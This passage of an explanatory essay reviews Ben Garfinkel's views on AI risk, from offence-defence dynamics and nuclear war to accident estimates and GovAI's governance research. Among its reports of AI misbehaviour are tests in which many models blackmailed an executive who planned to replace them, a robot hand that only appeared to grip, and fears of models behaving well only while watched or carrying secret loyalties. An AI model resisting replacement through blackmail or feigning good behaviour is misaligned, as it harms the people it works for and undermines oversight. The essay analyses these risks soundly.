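At first both sides find only a few flaws, and rarely the same ones, so extra effort mostly helps the attacker. Later the defender has found so many that the attacker has little left to exploit. The second measure changes in the same way. The attacker needs only two units of effort to expect one zero-day when the defender puts in five, but needs ten when the defender puts in nine.

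Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the front, while the attacker concentrates at a few points. But troops get in each other's way if they are packed too densely, which limits how many the attacker can use at any point. In the paper's example, an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, so a defender that can hold every point at half the maximum density can stop an army of any size.

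These results depend on strong assumptions. The software model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws during the search, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe relax some of these assumptions in an appendix. Diminishing returns do not remove the basic pattern, and the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might with similar AI tools. New flaws matter more, because if programmers add them faster than the defender can find them, the defender never catches up. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, although in practice someone still has to repair every affected machine.

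More generally, the pattern appears when the defender wins wherever it has full coverage, and has gaps at first but can eventually close them all. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. More interceptors might eventually form a solid barrier, but they would probably start hitting one another first. But drones can hover, coordinate and take on several opponents in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible, though far from certain, that very large swarms would eventually favour the defender.

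AI makes these questions more pressing because software is cheap to copy, and automated factories may make drones cheap too. The paper therefore gives a reason to doubt that more powerful AI weapons must favour attack. But Garfinkel and Dafoe do not say how close any real conflict is to the point where growth starts to help the defender, and attackers with an early advantage could do a great deal of damage before then. They also do not claim that an advantage for attackers leads to war. Many scholars think it does, because states feel more threatened and have more reason to strike first. Others argue that it makes the result of a war harder to predict, which could deter cautious leaders.

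### Replaying the Cold War

Garfinkel thinks that whether a great war breaks out is often contingent, and contingency is one part of his test for leverage. His example in 2023 was the Cold War. At its start, many people expected a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and some reportedly did not save for a pension. He guessed that if history were rerun many times with slightly different starting conditions, one of the two countries would use nuclear weapons against the other "at a bare minimum, a 10th of the time", and he thought even a figure above half might be defensible. He reasoned that a small change could have led to a different outcome in several crises, especially the Cuban Missile Crisis. His argument does not depend on these estimates, only on the outcome having been uncertain.

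Garfinkel's 2018 doubt about mid-sized wars still applies, though he admitted it was a "somewhat callous perspective". Most of the routes he describes could lead to a limited war as easily as to a nuclear one, so showing that AI makes war more likely would not be enough to satisfy him.

In 2023 he raised the further difficulty that preventing a war in one decade does not prevent it in the next. The longer the period, the harder it is to explain how anyone's efforts change the final result. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is about 37 per cent. Halving the yearly risk would raise that to about 61 per cent, a very large benefit to the people alive at the time, but war would still be almost certain over a thousand years.

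Garfinkel thought the yearly risk of war might keep falling towards zero, quickly enough that the total risk stays small. Alternatively, he thought people might only need to avoid war until something else removes the danger, such as a technical fix, a world government or settlement in space. In that case, preventing a war now would have permanent value because it would keep those possibilities open.

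Garfinkel thought in 2023 that the risk had mostly fallen since the Cold War began, though not steadily. Recent events make the first way out look less likely. Perry World House says nuclear risks have grown considerably over the past several years, citing the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 and the failure of the 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to agree on a final document. It is more hopeful about AI, because concern about the technology has already produced modest cooperation outside the old treaties. It suggests that nuclear powers may find it easier to agree on the use of AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear questions.

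## How he ranks these risks against accidents, and what he asks of governance research

Garfinkel's estimate of accident risk fell sharply before 2020 and had risen again by 2023. Both times, he thought accidents were probably easier to prevent than the political harms, and in 2023 he gave this as his reason for putting them first.

### The estimates, by date

In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long interview for 80,000 Hours, Garfinkel described how his mind had changed. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had first convinced him that a single AI system might cause a catastrophe. He now thought accidents on that scale were roughly a tenth as likely as he once had. He had become more concerned about other ways AI could affect the long run, but not enough to offset that drop. The interview came out in July 2020, but Robert Wiblin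 later said that it was first recorded nine months earlier and that Garfinkel had redone parts of it.

Answering questions online soon afterwards, Garfinkel put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1 to 1 per cent. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A reader inferred that his earlier estimate was between 1 and 10 per cent, and Garfinkel found that inference reasonable. He knew his new estimate was low for his field, but thought it was more than high enough to justify a lot of work.

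In May 2023 he told Hear This Idea that he had spent about six months switching between "low single digits" and "mid single digits" as his percentage estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe this century. He gave several other harms a chance of perhaps more than 10 per cent each. These included automated policing and the falling value of human labour damaging democracy, and people mishandling ethical questions about the design of AI systems, including whether some of them are conscious. He did not put a figure on the chance of a war caused by AI.

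His estimate of accident risk had therefore risen several-fold since 2020, and he did not explain why. He considered his method too loose for small differences in wording to matter. In early 2026 he wrote the director's note for GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which mentions harms from "economic dislocation to threats to national security" but does not rank risks or give probabilities. He may rank the risks differently today than he did in 2023.

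### What he thinks is wrong with the classic case

Garfinkel divides the classic argument for accident risk into three steps. The first is that one AI system will suddenly become far more capable than anything before it. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that a very capable system could still pursue a goal nobody wants. The third, instrumental convergence, is that most goals give a system a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot achieve them once it is off. He accepts the second step. He doubts the first because it relied on the idea that a program could rewrite its own code and immediately become cleverer, whereas machine learning systems improve through long computation on large amounts of data. He objects to the third because engineers do not choose designs at random. For example, most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open, but this gives no reason to expect engineers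 to build airliners that way.

In 2020 he compared the argument to a mathematical proof that has a doubtful assumption and some missing steps, but whose conclusion might still be true. In 2023 he thought closer study would probably make people less worried, but he saw maybe a 10 per cent chance that the arguments would turn out to be very strong. That chance could account for most of his estimate. To use invented figures, if catastrophe is 40 per cent likely when the arguments are strong and 0.5 per cent likely when they are weak, the overall risk is about 4.5 per cent. About 4 points of that come from the possibility that his criticisms are mistaken.

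### Why he puts the less likely risk first

In 2023 Garfinkel described two ways AI development could turn out. In the good outcome, developers learn to tell, before they release a system, whether it will do something catastrophic. Almost nobody wants a system that ignores its users' intentions, so developers use the safe methods once they exist. If someone still releases a dangerous system, people can use other AI systems to defend themselves. In the bad outcome, developers release powerful systems before they can tell which are safe, and the systems resist shutdown, wreck critical infrastructure or kill everyone.

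More work on safety and auditing, and more time before release, could make the good outcome more likely. He had no equally clear account of what would stop authoritarianism from spreading or competition from producing AI systems with morally bad designs. He had made a similar comparison in 2020, suggesting that some political dangers might require international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, while for accidents it might be enough for researchers to "put their heads down and work really hard on technical problems".

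An example with invented numbers shows how a less likely risk can deserve more effort. Suppose a funder can spend the same sum on reducing either of two risks.

| | Accident | Decline of democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance without the money | 4% | 20% |
| Share of the risk the money removes | One fifth | One hundredth |
| Chance with the money | 3.2% | 19.8% |
| Reduction | 0.8 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |

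If the two harms are equally bad, the funder does four times as much good by spending the money on preventing accidents, even though the political harm is five times as likely. But this ranking is easy to reverse, because the work on democracy would do as much good if it removed one twenty-fifth of its risk instead of one hundredth.

In 2020 Garfinkel said that, leaving aside how much anyone can do about either, improving the future if humanity survives is probably more important than preventing extinction. He thought the gap between a mediocre future and the best possible one was probably vast. His case for putting accidents first therefore depends heavily on their being easier to prevent, which he did not measure. He called his account speculative, and thought things would most likely turn out fine or badly whatever people did.

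### Competition and safety

The argument also assumes that developers will use safe methods when they have them. Garfinkel agreed in 2023 that competition makes companies less careful. Microsoft had rushed out a chatbot for its Bing search engine, and Alphabet, which depends on Google search for much of its revenue, had sped up its own in response. He thought both had moved too soon, since the chatbots still often made things up.

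Garfinkel doubted that competition would push companies into extreme risks. He could not imagine an American company releasing a system it believed had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, just to beat another American company. The people who run these companies are not sociopaths, he said, and they could ask the government to stop all of them at once. He found it easier to imagine a company ignoring a speculative 0.25 per cent chance of a substantial catastrophe.

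Small risks like that add up. If a hundred releases each carried an independent risk of 0.25 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 22 per cent. Even if each company's behaviour looked nearly reasonable, the total risk could still be far above Garfinkel's estimate.

Competition between states is more dangerous, because a country that falls behind may fear invasion and there is no higher government to enforce an agreement. Garfinkel mentioned stories that some physicists on the Manhattan Project thought the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, though he was not sure anyone had confirmed the stories. He said it is easier to see why people would accept such a risk in a world war.

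Almost everyone may want safe AI but differ in how much they would give up for it. Researchers at GovAI studied this problem in 2025 by examining company policies that allow weaker precautions if a competitor has already released a similar model. A safety technique with few drawbacks would spread as Garfinkel expects, but one that makes a system slower or less useful would face the same competitive pressure that he thinks makes the political harms so hard to prevent.

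### People who think accidents are much more likely

Garfinkel told Hear This Idea that people in his field quite commonly put the risk of unsafe AI causing a lasting catastrophe this century at around 20 per cent, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky put it closer to 99 per cent. One of the interviewers cited a survey of machine learning researchers, not just specialists in AI risk, in which about 48 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

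A central disagreement is about what AI systems learn from human feedback. Developers penalise a system when it acts violently or deceptively. Pessimists fear that it will learn to behave well only while someone can stop it, and will turn on people once nobody can. Garfinkel thought people too quickly dismissed the simpler possibility that a system trained this way will just be averse to violence.

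He argued that AI systems might acquire a stronger aversion to violence than humans have, because developers can penalise it more consistently than evolution did. Killing sometimes helped our ancestors to reproduce, yet most people today find it hard to kill, even when it would benefit them. The aversion extends to situations that evolution never penalised. For example, some drone operators develop post-traumatic stress, and few people would kill a chimpanzee with their bare hands for ten dollars.

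But evolution also produced sociopaths, and people who care about digital minds in distant galaxies billions of years from now, a concern nobody would have predicted from what helped people survive. Garfinkel therefore expected some AI systems to end up with strange goals or weak inhibitions, and thought it would be overconfident to feel calm about building them.

In the 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues, he predicted that if progress was gradual, people would see minor deception long before any system could destroy the world. Researchers had already trained a robot hand that only appeared to grip an object. He thought that with millions of systems in use, some would lie badly and people would catch them, as they catch children who lie.

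Later evidence supports the prediction but weakens the hope that training will produce a simple aversion to harm. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests of sixteen models from several developers. In one test, a model working for a fictional company read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models tried to blackmail him, although developers train such models not to cause harm. The test shows that a model can behave well in most conversations and still do serious harm when its goal is under threat. It does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement.

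Garfinkel's reassurance also depends on people having enough time to learn from small failures. A forecasting study that GovAI describes in its 2025 report found that language models had already passed thresholds of biological capability that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. The finding is about capability rather than misbehavior, but it suggests that people may have less time to learn than experts assumed.

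### Safeguards against concentrated power

Garfinkel said in 2023 that he could not see a clear way to protect democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, made the problem more specific by describing how a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey only him. Someone might also build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people rely on, or keep the most powerful systems for a small group.

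80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends several safeguards. More people could have access to powerful systems so they can check one another, though wide access has its own dangers. Inspectors could test systems for hidden agendas. Military AI could have firm rules against attacking civilians, and extreme actions could require approval from several independent authorities.

Inspections for secret loyalties do fairly well by Garfinkel's standard. As with safety audits, more researchers and time would plausibly improve them, and almost everyone except the person planning a coup has a reason to want them. But that person may be the one who decides whether to let inspectors in.

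Inspections would also do little to prevent a slower loss of power. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which people still vote, but elect whichever candidate offers the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. None of this requires a hidden loyalty or an illegal order. It is also closer to what Garfinkel fears, because the public loses its bargaining power without anyone overthrowing the government.

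Preventing accidents could make the political danger worse. A forum post, *Extreme power concentration*, argues that AI which reliably obeys its operators would give immense power to whoever controls it. In the invented example above, work on accidents reduced that risk by 0.8 percentage points. If the same work raised the chance of democratic decline from 20 to 21 per cent, it would do more harm than good. This is a reason to have safeguards against coups in place before reliable AI soldiers exist. It is not a good reason to leave AI unreliable, since a machine that disobeys a dictator might disobey everyone else too. Garfinkel's 2023 comparison of the two risks does not mention that reducing one could increase the other.

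### Has the justification drifted?

Garfinkel warned about "justification drift" in 2018, and by 2020 there were signs of it. That year, he said the safety researchers he had spoken to mostly no longer relied on the arguments in *Superintelligence*, and that many of the newer arguments existed only as a few blog posts.

One of these was a post by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought AI could be an existential danger even if progress was gradual. The economist Robin Hanson read it as a version of a familiar problem, in which someone hires an expert and cannot check the work. He objected that economists had found no reason to think a smarter expert makes this problem worse. Christiano replied, but the exchange did not go much further. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson later concluded that the economic research hardly applies, because it rarely considers workers more intelligent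 than their employers. Garfinkel was largely persuaded, but answering Hanson's objection does not show that Christiano's argument is right.

Garfinkel's own reasons for working on AI changed too. The risk of accidents first drew him to the subject. By 2020 he found the classic case for worrying about accidents much weaker and was more worried than before about other dangers from AI. In 2023 he ranked accidents first because he thought people could do more about them. He had warned about this pattern of continuing to work on AI while the reasons for doing so change. But in both 2018 and 2023 he considered how much people could do about a risk, and he had publicly lowered his estimate of the risk that brought most of his colleagues into the field.

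In 2020 Garfinkel said he would be uncomfortable encouraging someone with a natural inclination towards biology to give up work on biological risks for AI. He still thought society spent far too little on AI safety and governance. He estimated that all the money ever spent on such work with the long term in mind was less than the cost of making and marketing the 2017 film *The Boss Baby*.

A better criticism starts from his remark in 2023 that people tend to overestimate risks they have only begun to study. Someone who hears that bees pollinate crops and are dying quickly will worry, until they learn that most food does not depend on bees. People could overestimate new solutions in the same way. Preventing accidents may look more manageable than saving democracy partly because political scientists have spent centuries cataloguing how democracies fail, while hardly anyone has yet tried to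 control a highly capable AI system.

### What governance researchers should do

Garfinkel told Hear This Idea that the lasting effects of AI will probably depend mostly on a fairly small number of governments and companies. He wants governance researchers to help them decide well by answering the questions they face now and by training people they can hire or consult. In 2023 those questions included when companies should release their models, what the European Union's AI Act should require and how the United States should control chip exports.

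Garfinkel thought much of the earlier work in AI governance had been unproductive. In 2016 an AI system could beat the best human players at Go, but the system had almost no practical consequences. Researchers who cared about advanced AI either speculated without details or tried to draw lessons from distantly related things like Facebook's news feed. As systems improved, present decisions became easier to connect to later dangers. He also saw no need to talk to officials about the distant future. If a military use of AI might make nuclear war more likely, he thought it was enough to tell them that.

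His example of a useful question was whether the US government already had the legal authority to stop a company from training a large model it considered dangerous, or whether Congress would have to pass a new law. He had asked many people who knew American regulation and often got a blank look. A visiting fellow at GovAI with a background in philosophy, not law, had been working on the question for two months, and Garfinkel thought the fellow probably already understood it better than anyone else in the world.

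The question suits Garfinkel's ranking because it has a definite answer that an official could use to prevent an accident. Other questions are harder, such as whether the United States should make it difficult for large AI companies to buy small ones, which he considered. Doing so might slow progress, which could leave more time for safety work but could also shrink an American lead that would let the country pause later. It would also leave more companies competing, which would raise the chance that one of them is reckless. So even someone who cares only about accidents might not know which policy to support.

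In 2023, he guessed that fewer than ten people in the world understood both how American legislation works and how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. People often told him that a topic was already covered when only three people, or even one, worked on it. At the time, GovAI ran two fellowships a year for about 13 people each. In 2025, it took 74 fellows for three months of full-time work in London and Washington, and its research staff grew from 11 to 17. Former participants went on to places including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

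Much of GovAI's research in 2025 fits what Garfinkel asked for. His colleagues worked out how outsiders could check whether AI companies keep their safety promises. They also forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds of training computation by 2028, which matters for any law that applies above such a threshold. Luca Righetti estimated how AI might affect bioterrorism. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, though Righetti and the reviewers were very uncertain.

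But GovAI does not simply put accidents first. Its work on bioterrorism concerns misuse, and other projects compared the cost of data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates or measured how much AI speeds up legal work. GovAI lists six main research areas for 2025: risk management, threat modelling, US policy, economics, regulation and AI agents. None is devoted to democracy or war between great powers, the two political dangers Garfinkel has written about most. GovAI's economists study which jobs AI can do, which is relevant to his fears about democracy, but a study of firms' exposure to AI does not cover what happens to voters who lose their bargaining power.

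GovAI has also changed how it describes its purpose. In 2023 Garfinkel emphasised lasting effects. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* describes the mission as helping institutions make better decisions about AI, and the 2025 report describes it as helping decision-makers "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI". In his latest note, Garfinkel also asks how decision-makers can ensure that valuable systems are developed quickly and adopted widely. This may be only a change of wording, since he said in 2023 that GovAI used the idea of lasting effects mainly to set its own priorities. For 2026, GovAI planned a larger presence in Washington, new areas of research and training for careers outside research and policy.
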